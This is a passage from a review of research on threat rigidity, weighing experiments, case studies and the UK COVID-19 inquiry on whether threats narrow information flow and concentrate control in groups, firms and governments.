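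In the second experiment, the effect of threat differed by rank. Lower-ranking participants named 2.2 colleagues when facing a gain and 3.5 when facing a loss, while managers and executives named 2.9 in both cases. The first experiment showed a modest increase among managers, from 3.6 to 4.5, but it included only about eleven people below that rank for comparison. Srivastava suggests that senior people have fewer peers to consult because hierarchies narrow toward the top. Earlier research by Smith, Menon and Thompson found that high-status people thought of wider networks under threat, so the effect of rank remains unsettled. If Srivastava is right, the hospitals' nurses could be consulting more colleagues while the chief executive still hears from three deputies.

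A loss of control affected people differently from a loss of resources. When they had little control, participants who generally believe they shape their own fortunes named more colleagues (4.4 instead of 3.8 in the first experiment), while those who attribute outcomes to luck or other people named fewer (3.6 instead of 4.4). Srivastava urges caution because an experimenter cannot assign personality, so something else about these participants may explain the difference. Still, both experiments showed the same pattern, which a researcher would miss without separating loss of control from loss of resources.

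### Holding on to a first answer

People do not always use the information they are given. De Wit (2013) studied this problem in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, using a puzzle about a road accident. In the main experiment, 117 students read clues about four suspects that led nearly all of them to accuse the wrong man. Two supposed teammates then sent six more clues, which were enough to identify the real culprit when combined with the student's own. For some students, the teammates agreed with the accusation, while for others, each teammate accused a different innocent person.

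De Wit asked the students who faced disagreement how demanding they found it and how able they felt to resolve it, then subtracted the second rating from the first to get a threat score. Each point nearly doubled the odds that a student would keep the wrong answer instead of finding the right one. More threatened students also used fewer of their teammates' clues when explaining their decisions, although threat accounted for only about a tenth of the variation.

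Overall, students whose teammates disagreed with them were more likely to find the culprit. But the more threatened of these students were about as likely to keep the wrong answer as students whose teammates had agreed with them. A threatened chief executive who invites a skeptical pharmacist to a meeting may therefore hear the pharmacist's facts but gain little from them.

A later experiment with 51 students used video messages and also measured the students' heart and blood vessel activity. Students who reported more threat were again more likely to keep the wrong answer, and so were students whose physical measurements indicated more threat. Neither measure alone predicted how many of their teammates' clues they used, but students who both reported threat and showed it physically used fewer. The evidence that threat makes people keep their first answer is therefore stronger than the evidence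 that it makes them ignore other people's information. However, De Wit cites earlier research in which groups facing financial or physical hazards, such as a possible loss of oxygen, paid less attention to peripheral information.

The direction of cause is uncertain in both experiments, because de Wit measured how threatened the students felt instead of making some of them feel threatened. A student who had just worked out the answer would feel able to resolve the disagreement, and so would score low on threat. In a smaller study, de Wit assigned 40 people to recall a stressful event in which they had either had control or lacked it. Those who recalled lacking control said they would defend their own view more firmly in a disagreement (4.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale), but the disagreement was imaginary.

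The students' first answer was also always wrong, as de Wit notes. If they had started with the right culprit, ignoring two mistaken teammates would have helped them.

### What people can report about themselves

Martins, da Silva Junior and colleagues (2026), in *From Threat Rigidity to Sabotage*, surveyed 229 IT professionals in eight countries about digital changes at work that might threaten them. Contrary to the theory and the researchers' expectations, threat rigidity did not reduce team learning, but it was associated with negative emotions and sabotage.

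One possible explanation is that a team can learn without that information reaching the top. The hospitals' IT staff might learn a great deal from one another during the outage while headquarters hears none of it. The survey's results are also reported only for threat rigidity as a whole, so they do not show whether narrower information affects learning differently from tighter control.

Questionnaires are the best way to learn whether people felt threatened, and employees can say whether a manager still asks for their opinion. But people cannot report information that never reached them. A hospital chief executive who has heard only from three deputies does not know what the night nurse would have said. The executive may sincerely report being well informed because nobody disagreed, and the researcher would then miss the narrowing of information.

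Answers that one person gives at one time also tend to vary together. Someone who is angry with an employer may describe the workplace as rigid, report bad feelings and admit to sabotage, which could exaggerate the links among all three. The same anger would probably lead that person to give the team low marks for learning. Martins and colleagues found no such link, which makes their result harder to dismiss, though loyalty to the team might have offset the effect of anger on the marks. Comparing the answers with records like the hedge fund's messages would help show whether these feelings distorted them.

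### Groupthink

Irving Janis described groupthink as an extreme search for agreement within a decision-making group. Members silence their own doubts, press dissenters to conform and come to believe that everyone agrees. They then consult few outside experts, consider few alternatives and favor evidence that supports their plan. Janis developed the idea from American policy failures, including the poor defense of Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

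Staw, Sandelands and Dutton suspected that threat, more than cohesion, caused groupthink, because all of Janis's cases involved an external threat. According to Psych Safety, they also cited an experiment in which making groups more cohesive did not worsen their decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction. Janis himself moved partway toward their view. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, reports that he added high stress from external threats to his list of causes after studying the Watergate cover-up.

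Views seem to converge when a group faces an outside opponent. Griffin, Tesluk and Jacobs (1995), in *Bargaining cycles and work-related attitudes*, found that teachers surveyed in the year of their contract negotiations held more similar attitudes toward pay, benefits and school administration than teachers surveyed a year before or after. Threat may have caused this similarity, but a union could have had the same effect by explaining its case to every member during the year.

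Janis's own comparisons weaken the argument that threat causes groupthink. Janis contrasted the failures with two decisions that groups had made well, and one of them was the American response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Few groups have faced a graver external threat. If threat accompanied a success as well as the failures, its presence in the failures proves little. (McCauley later argued that the missile crisis contained both, because the president's advisers quickly agreed on a tough military response and only then thought carefully about what form it should take.)

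In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues analyzed ten historical cases statistically. Esser reports that they found support for faults in a group's organization and procedures as a cause of groupthink, but not for cohesion or a provocative situation. Such studies depend on what counts as groupthink, and researchers have applied the term loosely. The Psychologist quotes Janis as requiring practically all of the eight symptoms to be present, yet Esser lists an analysis of price-fixing in the electrical industry that identified only three.

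In the 1992 paper *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues used experiments to separate the two suspected causes, cohesion and threat. They created cohesion with group labels and threatened the members' self-esteem. Groups that experienced both made poor decisions. In a later experiment, groups in the same position made significantly better decisions if the researchers gave them an excuse for possible failure, which suggests that members had been protecting the group's image. The members' own reports of groupthink symptoms did not show the same combined effect. The hospitals' board might therefore get better decisions by promising on Monday morning that nobody would be blamed for the first day's mistakes, but the experiments threatened members' self-esteem, not an organization's survival.

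Turner and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which the leader's behavior mattered more than group cohesion. In 1977 Flowers gave four-person groups a case about a school in crisis. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and shared less of the information they had, whether the members were friends or strangers. In 1985 Leana also found that groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions, but that groups whose members knew one another shared more information than groups of strangers. In these experiments directive leadership came first and narrowed the group's information as a result, whereas Martins argued that threatened organizations restrict information first and tighten control afterward.

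## Whether threat centralizes control in small groups

Flowers and Leana gave groups directive leaders and studied the effect on the groups' information. According to the threat-rigidity hypothesis, threat itself turns ordinary leaders into directive ones. To test this, researchers have to threaten some groups, leave others alone, and compare who gains influence in each.

Take the chief executive and three deputies on the first morning of the cyberattack. Control tightens among these four people if the deputies defer more to the chief executive, and also if the chief executive takes less notice of the deputies. The hypothesis predicts both, but either could happen without the other. If the deputies defer more while the chief executive becomes keener to hear from them, they have not lost much control. (The rule that ward managers must phone headquarters moves decisions between levels of an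 organization, which experiments on small groups cannot observe.)

Early studies disagreed about whether stress centralizes control in groups, as Driskell and Salas explain in *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (1991). In 1955 Lanzetta found that stressed groups of four asked for opinions more often, discussed more and competed less for leadership. But in 1958 Hamblin found that group members accepted more of their leader's suggestions under stress. In Torrance's studies of military teams, members under stress deferred more to their leaders, but leaders also sought more advice from members.

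In a flight simulator study that Driskell and Salas describe, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. This is good evidence that deference can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that emergencies increase it, because a first officer might be just as reluctant to overrule a captain on a routine flight.

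### Threat or uncertainty

A group in a crisis is usually both threatened and uncertain, and either condition could lead it to rely on one person. In *To centralize or not to centralize*, Argote, Turner and Fichman (1989) studied how threat and uncertainty affect a group's structure and performance.

Uncertainty alone might lead a group to centralize control. When nobody knows what to do, letting one person choose saves time, and a group might do that as readily while waiting to hear about a research grant as during a cyberattack. A researcher who does not separate uncertainty from threat could therefore mistake an effect of uncertainty for an effect of threat.

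Kamphuis (2010), in the conference presentation *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, lists the 1989 study as earlier evidence that threat constricts control. But "threat" has a very broad meaning in that study. Kamphuis and Vogelaar (2007), in *Dreiging*, an article on danger in peacekeeping missions, cite the 1989 study as an example of research that defines threat merely as a coming event with possible negative consequences. They object that this definition does not specify the consequences, and that what threatens one person may not threaten another. By that definition, a student who might get a poor mark and a soldier who might drive over a mine are both under threat.

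### Navy trainees who expected tear gas

Driskell and Salas tested the hypothesis on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student sat alone and looked at 25 slides, choosing which of two checkerboard patterns on each had more white. He gave a first answer, saw his partner's answer and then gave a final one. The patterns were so evenly matched that the students had no real basis for choosing, and on most slides the researchers made the partner's answer differ from the student's. They counted how often each student kept his first answer.

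Some students had a partner called Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others had a partner called Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. In the stressful conditions, the researchers fitted the room with warning signs and exhaust vents and warned the students that a small amount of tear gas would enter during the task, though they never released any. They also told these students that only their own final score would count as the team's score.

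| Share of disagreements in which the student kept his own answer | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Student ranked below his partner | 57.0% | 41.1% |
| Student ranked above his partner | 73.3% | 59.5% |

Under stress, both higher-ranking and lower-ranking students kept fewer of their answers. If stress had centralized control, the higher-ranking students should have kept more. The gap between the ranks grew from 16 percentage points to 18, a change far too small to distinguish from chance.

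If a senior and a junior student in a real pair made their final choices independently, both would end up with the senior student's answer in about 32% of disagreements without stress and 35% with stress. Both would end up with the junior student's answer in about 15% without stress and 17% with it. The senior student would therefore win about two thirds of the disagreements they settled, with or without stress. On these numbers, threat makes people more willing to give way but does not change who has more influence.

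The same calculation implies that in 24% of disagreements under stress, each student would adopt the other's answer, which people talking to each other would not do. But each student's partner was a videotape, the same one for everyone in a given condition, so nobody could argue, interrupt or fall silent. The experiment therefore could not capture a deputy who would normally object but says nothing because the chief executive looks tense.

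The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the gas warning from that of the instruction about scores, because the researchers always gave the two together. Driskell and Salas suggest that stressed people might give way more often because they want to check their judgment against someone else's or because they want to share responsibility for the result. The second reason may have had little to do with tear gas, since a student who has just learned that the whole team's score depends on him has good reason to rely on his partner even without a gas warning.

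Driskell and Salas describe the Navy students as more receptive to information, but the partner supplied only an answer, with no reasons or evidence. De Wit's students, who received real clues, were more likely to keep a wrong answer when they felt threatened. They had worked out their answers from evidence, whereas the Navy students were guessing, and a guess is easier to give up. The threats also differed, because De Wit measured how much students felt threatened by the disagreement itself, which may make people defensive in a way that tear gas does not.

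### Planning teams who expected thin air

Kamphuis begins with an ambush in Iraq. A company's commanders took it for a small hit-and-run attack and ordered a reaction force straight into it, interpreting conflicting reports to fit their first belief. They also refused useful help from the battalion, the level above them, which Kamphuis attributes to a drive to stay in control. The case fits the hypothesis, but the commanders kept control by shutting out their own superiors, so control tightened within the company without moving up the army's hierarchy.

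In the experiment that followed, three-person teams of civilians planned how to evacuate a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence and judged which roads were safe. Another handled logistics, including vehicles and the condition of the roads. The third, in charge of operations, led the team. Each had knowledge the others lacked, and messages sometimes reached the wrong person. For example, a patrol told the logistics member that a mountain pass was free of rebels, which the intelligence member needed to know.

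The threatened teams believed they were in a study of teamwork at high altitude. The researchers told them the oxygen in their climate chamber might fall to the level found at up to 6,000 meters, and a physician explained that they might have trouble breathing, vomit or faint. The oxygen level never changed.

Thirteen teams worked under threat and thirteen without it. The table gives each difference as d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The last column gives two-tailed p-values recalculated from Kamphuis's test statistics. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if threat had no effect.

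| Difference under threat | How the researchers measured it | d | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader exerted more control | Questionnaire | 1.17 | .008 |
| Leader involved the team less | Questionnaire | 0.76 | .07 |
| Team deliberated less | Content of e-mails | 1.05 | .02 |
| Members had less overview of the situation | Questionnaire | 1.03 | .02 |
| Members opened fewer relevant "hidden" messages | Computer log | 0.72 | .09 |
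| Members distributed information less well | Computer log | 0.90 | .04 |
| Members forwarded fewer messages that others had missed | Computer log | 0.71 | .09 |
| Evacuation plan had more errors | Errors in the plan | 2.06 | below .001 |

These are large effects. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.17 means the average threatened leader exerted more control than about 88% of the leaders in unthreatened teams. But with so few teams, the true d for leadership control could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.0.

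Kamphuis's p-values are about half of those in the table, which implies one-tailed tests. Such a test counts only differences in the predicted direction as evidence. This is defensible when nobody seriously expects the opposite result, but Driskell and Salas had already found that leaders became more receptive under stress. With two-tailed tests, three of the eight differences miss the usual threshold of .05, including the difference in how much leaders involved their teams. After a strict correction for running eight tests, only the difference in errors would remain significant. Still, all eight differences are in the predicted direction, which would be surprising if threat had no effect.

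(The presentation lists 81 participants but 26 teams of three, which would need only 78 people. The published abstract gives 27 teams. Kamphuis probably left one team out of the analysis in the presentation, since the test statistics match 26.)

Threat had its largest effect on errors, but tighter control may not have been the cause. The threatened teams also overlooked messages and distributed information badly, and either could ruin an evacuation plan even if the leader shared control. They deliberated less too, but that could mean either that the leader cut discussion short or that three worried people wanted to finish and leave the chamber.

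*Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, an experiment on 105 people in groups of three, found that the threat of electric shocks reduced free riding, in which people benefit from a shared fund without contributing their share. The drop in forwarded messages therefore need not mean that threat makes people selfish. Contributing money requires only willingness to help, but forwarding a message also requires noticing that a colleague has missed it, and Kamphuis's threatened teams noticed less.

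### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The Navy students judged checkerboards, and neither partner knew anything that the other did not. Kamphuis cites this task as one that researchers can control well but in which people hardly need one another. An evacuation plan requires somebody to combine three people's knowledge and settle conflicts between them. A leader who feels pressed can easily take over that job, which did not exist in the checkerboard task.

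The experiments also measured different things. Driskell and Salas counted how often people gave up an answer. Kamphuis asked how much control leaders exerted and examined how much the teams discussed. Both results could hold for the same leader. A chief executive might end discussions early and issue more orders, yet still accept a pharmacist's word on whether a drug is safe. Argote and colleagues studied the structure of the whole group, which could become more centralized even if the leader's behavior stayed the same, for instance if two quiet members stopped talking to each other.

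The studies also differed in whether anyone had authority over the group. The Navy students had ranks but no leader. A student who outranked Seaman Webster could ignore his answer, but could not give him an order or tell him to stop talking. Kamphuis's teams had a designated leader whose role was to direct the others, and threat seems to have made these leaders more directive. This suggests that threat may increase a leader's control in groups that already have a leader, which is a narrower claim than that threat creates one.

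*Tug-of-War*, a dissertation on teams, gives even more weight to the existing structure. It argues that threatened people may seek power to protect themselves, and that a team will fall into power struggles if its structure encourages members to protect themselves individually. Kamphuis's teams had to produce a single plan, so their members had little to gain by fighting over who led. Three hospital deputies who expect only two of them to keep their jobs after the inquiry might behave very differently.

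Driskell and Salas suggest another explanation, based on size: the leader of a small group stays open to everyone because the members are the only source of information, while the head of a large organization can rely on a few trusted subordinates. This is sensible, but the oxygen experiment counts against it, because the leaders there tightened control even though they also depended on two colleagues for knowledge they lacked.

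Driskell and Salas distinguish stress that continues whatever the group does from stress that ends when the group performs well. Both experiments used the first kind, since the groups' answers about a checkerboard or an evacuation plan could not remove the tear gas or thin air. In this respect they differ from a real emergency such as a cyberattack, which good decisions can end. Being able to end the threat might make a leader value other people's knowledge more, or convince the leader that nobody else can be trusted with the decision. Gladstein and Reilly's business game came closer, since groups could improve their simulated company's position, and they found no centralization. But they had only 24 groups, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

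### Whom the group follows

Control can also concentrate in someone other than the leader. In *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, Xue (2022) formed 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member with no power, and had them deal with a crisis. People were more likely to name the expert as the most influential member when the expert was competent, and more likely to name the leader when the expert was incompetent. The teams tended to make the correct choice whoever had the most influence.

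Xue presents this as a challenge to threat rigidity. It does challenge the idea that threatened groups blindly follow whoever is in charge, but it is weaker evidence about whether influence becomes concentrated. The question "who was the most influential?" produces a name even in a team whose members had almost equal influence. And a team that defers to one expert has concentrated its influence as much as a team that defers to its leader. Xue also compares good experts with bad ones rather than a crisis with normal conditions, so the results cannot show what the crisis changed.

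The result is encouraging for the hospitals only if people can tell whether the head of IT is competent. They probably can in a familiar kind of outage, because they remember how the last one went. In a new kind of attack, the head of IT may sound just as confident but know little more than anyone else.

Researchers could avoid some of these ambiguities by recording what people do instead of asking them who was in charge. *Evaluating Stress Manipulations in Scenario-Based Command and Control Training* (Hoogeboom and van de Beld, 2026) used film of 11 pairs of Dutch police officers practicing three arrests. In the first, the suspect was only verbally aggressive. In the last, he threatened the officers with a knife while his wife threw a beer can. The researchers coded the officers' behavior, including instructions, questions and objections, and trained a neural network to identify which of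 the three arrests the codes came from.

The network identified the calmest arrest every time and the middle one 72% of the time, but almost never the most dangerous one. Hoogeboom and van de Beld conclude that high stress shows up mainly in the body, because a network that used heart measurements identified the most dangerous arrest 57% of the time. That conclusion is doubtful because the network using heart measurements was right only about 31% of the time across all three arrests, slightly worse than guessing. It may simply have applied the label "high stress" too often.

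The study is preliminary and does not measure centralization. Every pair also went through the arrests in the same order, so practice may have hidden some effects of stress. But its codes would be very useful for testing the hypothesis, because counting who gave instructions and who raised objections would show directly whether one officer had taken over. The weak results suggest that such changes may be harder to see in trained professionals than in civilians who have just met.

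### Teams that centralize midway

Much of the research on centralization compares groups that are always centralized with groups that never are, but a crisis makes a group switch. *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* (2011) reports an experiment in which 93 four-person teams changed structure partway through a command-and-control simulation. Teams that moved from decentralized to centralized decisions adapted less well than teams that moved the other way.

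A team that centralizes normally becomes less adaptable, because members wait for one person's decision, but more efficient, because they stop duplicating one another's work. The teams that had started out decentralized became less adaptable but no more efficient. This may be because a leader who has not been making the decisions lacks the knowledge and routines for it, while the other members are used to acting without asking. At the hospitals, ward managers who have moved staff on their own authority for years would have to wait for answers from an office that has never drawn up a ward rota.

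Kamphuis makes a similar argument about armies that let the people nearest the action make decisions ("edge" command). If threat makes such an army centralize, it loses a great deal of information and leaves decisions to people who don't know enough to make them. Kamphuis thinks this would be worse than having been centralized from the start. The 2011 experiment supports the argument, but its researchers imposed the change and did not threaten anyone. A team that chose to centralize might do so more gradually, or keep consulting informally with the people who know most. A frightened team might also handle the change worse.

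Some evidence favors centralized groups. In *Decision Centralization and Learning from Experience in Groups*, Park, Gonzalez and Puranam (2025) compared individuals, centralized groups and decentralized groups that made repeated decisions and learned from the results. Centralized groups revised their views the most and did the most exploring, which means departing from what has worked so far in order to learn something new. Individuals came second and decentralized groups last. People the researchers appointed as leaders became more active learners than people deciding alone.

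This suggests that putting one person in charge need not make a group rigid. A decentralized group may keep choosing the familiar option because it is the only one everybody accepts, and a leader can overrule that choice. If the hospitals' paper forms are failing, a chief executive with full control could replace them within hours, while five site managers might spend the whole day debating what to do.

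But Park and colleagues' leaders were learning from regular feedback, and the comparison did not involve threat. Threat made Laycock's participants keep more closely to whatever looked best at the time, which leaves less room for exploring. A threatened leader may therefore feel opposing pressures from being in charge and from the threat. An experiment could test which is stronger by assigning leaders to some groups and threatening half of them. It would need to record the options they tried as well as the people they consulted.

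### Training the whole team

Driskell and Salas doubt that teaching junior people to speak up is enough to overcome deference, because they see deference as a normal product of status and not as a personal failing. They cite a study in which assertiveness training led lower-status members to take part somewhat more, but the higher-status members responded with considerable hostility. They also mention a captain who answered a copilot's repeated advisories with "Just look out the damn window." Teaching that copilot to be more assertive would not have taught the captain to listen, so they recommend changing the behavior of both.

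In a second experiment, Kamphuis tried training whole teams. At the Netherlands Defence Academy, 174 officer cadets worked in 58 teams of three on the same kind of evacuation plan, under either high or low threat. Some teams in each condition first took a short course on who knew what, which explained each member's position and then guided the team through a discussion of how to combine their expertise. The course was meant as a quicker alternative to cross-training, in which all members learn each other's jobs.

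In untrained teams, threat made members less aware of who knew what, and it made them coordinate less well and monitor one another's performance less. It had none of these effects in trained teams. This evidence is useful because the researchers imposed both the threat and the training, and because a hospital could run the same training in an afternoon. The chief executive and deputies could establish, before any attack, which of them understands the pharmacy system.

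Kamphuis reports this experiment's results for awareness, coordination and monitoring, but not for how much control the leaders exerted. A leader who knows what each colleague can contribute may ask for it, but could also use that knowledge to give more precise orders, which would improve coordination while tightening control. The course therefore looks like a promising way to protect teamwork under threat, but the experiment does not appear to have tested whether it stops a leader from taking over.

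## Whether crises centralize control in firms and governments

Experiments on small groups can show whether a leader takes over a meeting, but not whether decisions move from hospital wards to headquarters or from a health department to a prime minister. Researchers have to study those shifts in real firms and governments, where they can't threaten some and leave others alone for comparison.

Whether authority moves upward in a crisis is a separate question from whether organizations do better when it does. If a highly centralized government handles an epidemic badly, that may count against centralization, but it does not show that the epidemic caused the centralization, since the government may have worked that way for decades. It is also possible that nearly every organization centralizes in a crisis and benefits from it.

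### Hermann's model

According to Driskell and Salas, the claim that stress concentrates decisions at the top is one of the most frequently cited in research on organizations. The political scientist Charles Hermann presented an early and influential version in a 1963 paper, which Boin (2008) reprints in *Crisis Management* alongside a later revision.

Hermann used "contraction of authority" to mean that decisions move up the hierarchy, that fewer people take part in them, or that the same people have more decisions to make. The hospitals' rule about phoning headquarters moves decisions up. Meeting with only three deputies reduces the number of people involved, though all of them were already at the top. The outage also gives the chief executive new decisions, such as whether to turn ambulances away. It is odd to count this as contraction, because it adds to the chief executive's workload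 without taking authority from anyone.

Hermann's model is a feedback loop. A crisis reduces the number of channels through which people exchange information and concentrates authority in fewer people. These decision-makers come under greater stress, so they consult even fewer people and quarrel more with the rest of the organization. Staff respond by staying home, missing deadlines or no longer reporting problems. Their withdrawal closes more channels, and the leaders do not find out when a decision has gone wrong. In Hermann's model, tighter control therefore causes some of the loss of information, whereas Martins thought the loss of information came first.

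Some of the evidence came from Dean Pruitt's study in a US government department, where the more a problem endangered American objectives, the higher the rank of the official who had to approve the response. But such problems also required more coordination, so approval by a more senior official did not necessarily mean that fewer people were involved. Morris Janowitz's work on the military, also used as evidence, suggests that authority can move upward because people lower down give it away. As a situation comes to resemble a crisis, officers find it easier to say that a new problem is outside their jurisdiction and needs orders from above. Similarly, a ward manager who is unsure whether a handwritten prescription is safe may be glad to phone headquarters.

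Hermann called these cases illustrations, not conclusive evidence, and deliberately looked only at processes that harm organizations. Because the cases were chosen to fit the argument, they cannot show how often crises centralize control. Some also do not fit Hermann's own definition of a crisis very well. Hermann defined a crisis as an unanticipated threat to important values that leaves little time to respond, yet one of the examples was a growing backlog at the US Patent Office.

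### When control spreads out or nobody takes it

In 1993, 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin re-examined the argument that crises centralize control. Early research had focused on international confrontations, such as the outbreak of the First World War, where one would expect a few people at the top to decide. When they added riots, fires and accidents, they found seven patterns other than centralization.

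In some crises, people lower in the hierarchy gained more control. After an explosion aboard the Apollo 13 spacecraft, flight managers on the ground gradually gave the astronauts a larger part in deciding how to get home. During Dutch riots in the early 1980s, a police commander's request for reinforcements was supposed to go to the mayor and then to the provincial governor, who would consult the Home Office. Commanders phoned one another instead and got permission afterward. A government can also delegate authority before a crisis. American presidents since Eisenhower have authorized some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if a first strike disables Washington.

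In other crises, agencies competed for control, as the American armed services did when planning the failed rescue of hostages in Iran. Leaders may also insist that a crisis is somebody else's responsibility, or deliberately avoid making a decision.

The Heysel Stadium disaster of 1985 shows that a centralized organization can have nobody in control. British soccer fans attacked Italian fans before a match in Brussels, and 39 people died in the panic. For about 25 minutes beforehand, police officers in that part of the stadium could see the danger growing. They had no specific orders for it, they could not reach their commander, and the chain of command did not allow them to contact anyone higher.

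The commander had formal authority (the right to decide) but lacked real authority (effective control over decisions). A researcher who read only the police force's rules would have called the force centralized without seeing that no one was making decisions.

't Hart and colleagues then predicted when each pattern would occur. They distinguished "mechanistic" organizations, which rely on hierarchy and formal chains of command, from "pragmatic" ones, which organize people around projects. The table simplifies their predictions.

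| Time people think they have | Organization before the crisis | Leaders at the top | People on the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Mechanistic | Try to centralize further | Do nothing |
| Little | Pragmatic | Let control move down informally, or avoid responsibility | Act on their own judgment |
| More | Mechanistic | Centralize, amid rivalry between agencies | Carry out plans, amid rivalry |
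| More | Pragmatic | Delegate formally, amid rivalry | Carry out responses in varied ways, amid rivalry |

If the hospital network is mechanistic, we should expect headquarters to demand more control on Monday morning while ward managers who can't get through by phone wait for instructions. A researcher would report centralization after interviewing only the chief executive, but paralysis after spending the day on a ward.

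The cases refute the claim that crises always centralize control, but they do not show how common the exceptions are, because 't Hart and colleagues chose them to illustrate alternatives. The paper lists seven alternatives, so almost any response to a crisis will match at least one. The predictions in the table therefore matter more than the list, but the paper only proposes them and does not test them. They also depend on time pressure rather than the severity of the threat, so we would learn little about the effects of threat itself even if tests confirmed them.

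The Gulf War gives mixed support to the prediction by 't Hart and colleagues that rivalry between agencies grows when there is more time to decide. More than five months passed between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 and the American-led attack, yet *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* reports that presidents are most powerful in crises and that bureaucratic politics diminishes. It also reports that such politics best explains how officials drew up the options and how mid-level careerists behaved. A president may well make the final choice alone, then, even when rival departments have fought over which options to present.

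### Who decided in Britain's pandemic

The UK's response to COVID-19 is unusually well documented because a public inquiry collected ministers' messages, official minutes and testimony. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, by the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), examines how the governments in London, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made decisions.

In January and February 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired COBR, the British government's emergency committee, because the health department led on pandemics. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, took over as chair in early March and made the key strategic decisions from then on. Hallett thinks authority should have moved up to him by February 18 at the latest, because one department could not run the response to an emergency that affected every department.

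In mid-March the government tried to delegate by setting up four groups of ministers, one each for health, public services, the economy and international matters, with the power to make collective decisions. Johnson told the inquiry that so many decisions were difficult and sensitive that they ended up coming back to the prime minister.

Faults in the groups' design also played a part. Their responsibilities overlapped, and the ministers who chaired them were supposed to hold their own departments to account. An adviser in Downing Street worried that the health department was overwhelmed, but because Hancock chaired the health group, there was little opportunity to examine how the department was supplying ventilators and protective equipment. If delegation fails for reasons like these, control will return to the top even if the leader was willing to share it.

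Four senior ministers, known as the Quad, began meeting while Johnson was ill with COVID-19 in April, and he kept convening them after he returned to work. At the end of May, a strategy committee and an operations committee replaced the four ministerial groups. Before these committees met, Johnson would discuss decisions with a few ministers and the two chief scientific and medical advisers. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that officials in effect argued for a course of action and the committees then approved it, bypassing the usual Cabinet process. Hallett concludes that special structures like these in effect supplanted the Cabinet.

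Authority moved upward in London, and fewer ministers shared it. It is less clear that the threat caused this, because Hallett does not measure how often the same government had bypassed its Cabinet before the pandemic. The two committees copied a model that officials thought had worked well for leaving the European Union. Part of the centralization may therefore have been a dominant response learned during that earlier political struggle.

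The other UK governments faced the same virus but made decisions differently. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, a small group of ministers also held authority in Scotland, while the full Welsh Cabinet took part in decisions and mostly reached them by consensus. In Northern Ireland, departments kept their operational independence and political disputes harmed decision-making.

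Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, held "gold command" meetings with a few ministers and advisers. The Independent's *Sturgeon’s ‘gold command’ meetings ‘reduced transparency’, Covid inquiry finds* (2025) reports that nobody took minutes and that the rest of the Cabinet later ratified the group's decisions. The smaller group therefore held much of the real authority, although the Cabinet kept its formal role.

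These differences are strong evidence against the idea that a severe threat is enough to centralize a government. Nor did the more centralized governments all do better or all do worse. In the autumn of 2020, Scotland's small group quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown. Johnson's small group imposed weak restrictions in England despite warnings, and a national lockdown followed on November 5. The Welsh Cabinet was advised on October 5 that it needed further restrictions but did not begin a two-week "firebreak" until October 23. Four governments are too few to separate the effect of centralization from the effects of their other differences.

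### Which advice reached ministers

Scientific advice came mainly through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which was meant to give decision-makers a single source. Expert committees like this are a precedent for a trusted AI adviser. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. But it produced a consensus view, so a minister who read only its conclusions might not learn how many scientists had doubts. The two chief advisers, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, said they agreed in the vast majority of cases and could explain any disagreements to ministers.

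Concentrating decisions seems to have improved the flow of advice in one respect. While the four ministerial groups existed, scientific advice went directly into meetings in Downing Street, but Vallance found it less clear how it was reaching the groups. After two committees replaced the groups, ministers became better at asking questions. This conflicts with Hermann's loop, in which concentrating authority in fewer people closes communication channels.

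Wales had the opposite combination, with shared control but a narrow channel for expert advice. Public Health Wales, the agency with expertise in infectious disease, normally spoke to ministers only through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, could not rule out that hearing the agency's views more directly would have changed what the government did. This restriction was already normal before the pandemic, but an observer who first looked in March 2020 might easily have mistaken it for an effect of threat.

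In London, the health department's assurances to central government were a serious problem. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that the department's top official failed to correct Hancock's unjustified assurances about its ability to cope. Including more ministers in the discussions might have led to more questions about those assurances, but the ministers would still have lacked the facts. Limited testing also meant that nobody knew how far the virus had spread.

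By the autumn, some warnings were clearly reaching Johnson's government, but it did not act on them firmly enough. This fits poorly with threat-rigidity research, which tends to treat bad decisions as a sign that information did not get through.

According to modeling cited by the inquiry, locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1. It would be a mistake to attribute those deaths to centralized control, because the inquiry found that all four governments acted too late, including the Welsh one, whose Cabinet was fully involved.

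### Whether anyone could disagree

Dissent is harder to trace than advice, because people who expect to be ignored may leave no record. David Crossman, the Scottish Government's chief scientist for health, played no part in the response until March 2020. He told the inquiry that it was uncertain whether raising concerns more loudly would have had much effect. In Northern Ireland, Hallett found very few people who could offer informed challenge. The health department's chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer controlled much of the advice that reached other ministers, and a local scientific group could not start work until the adviser returned from an absence.

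Hallett also found that the chief scientific and medical advisers across the four governments worked exceptionally well together, and considers free debate among advisers essential in an emergency. But the inquiry describes the culture at the center of the British government as toxic and chaotic, and Markson reports its finding that this culture made decision-making harder than it had to be. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that the inquiry also blamed poor decisions partly on a lack of diverse views and experience around the Cabinet table.

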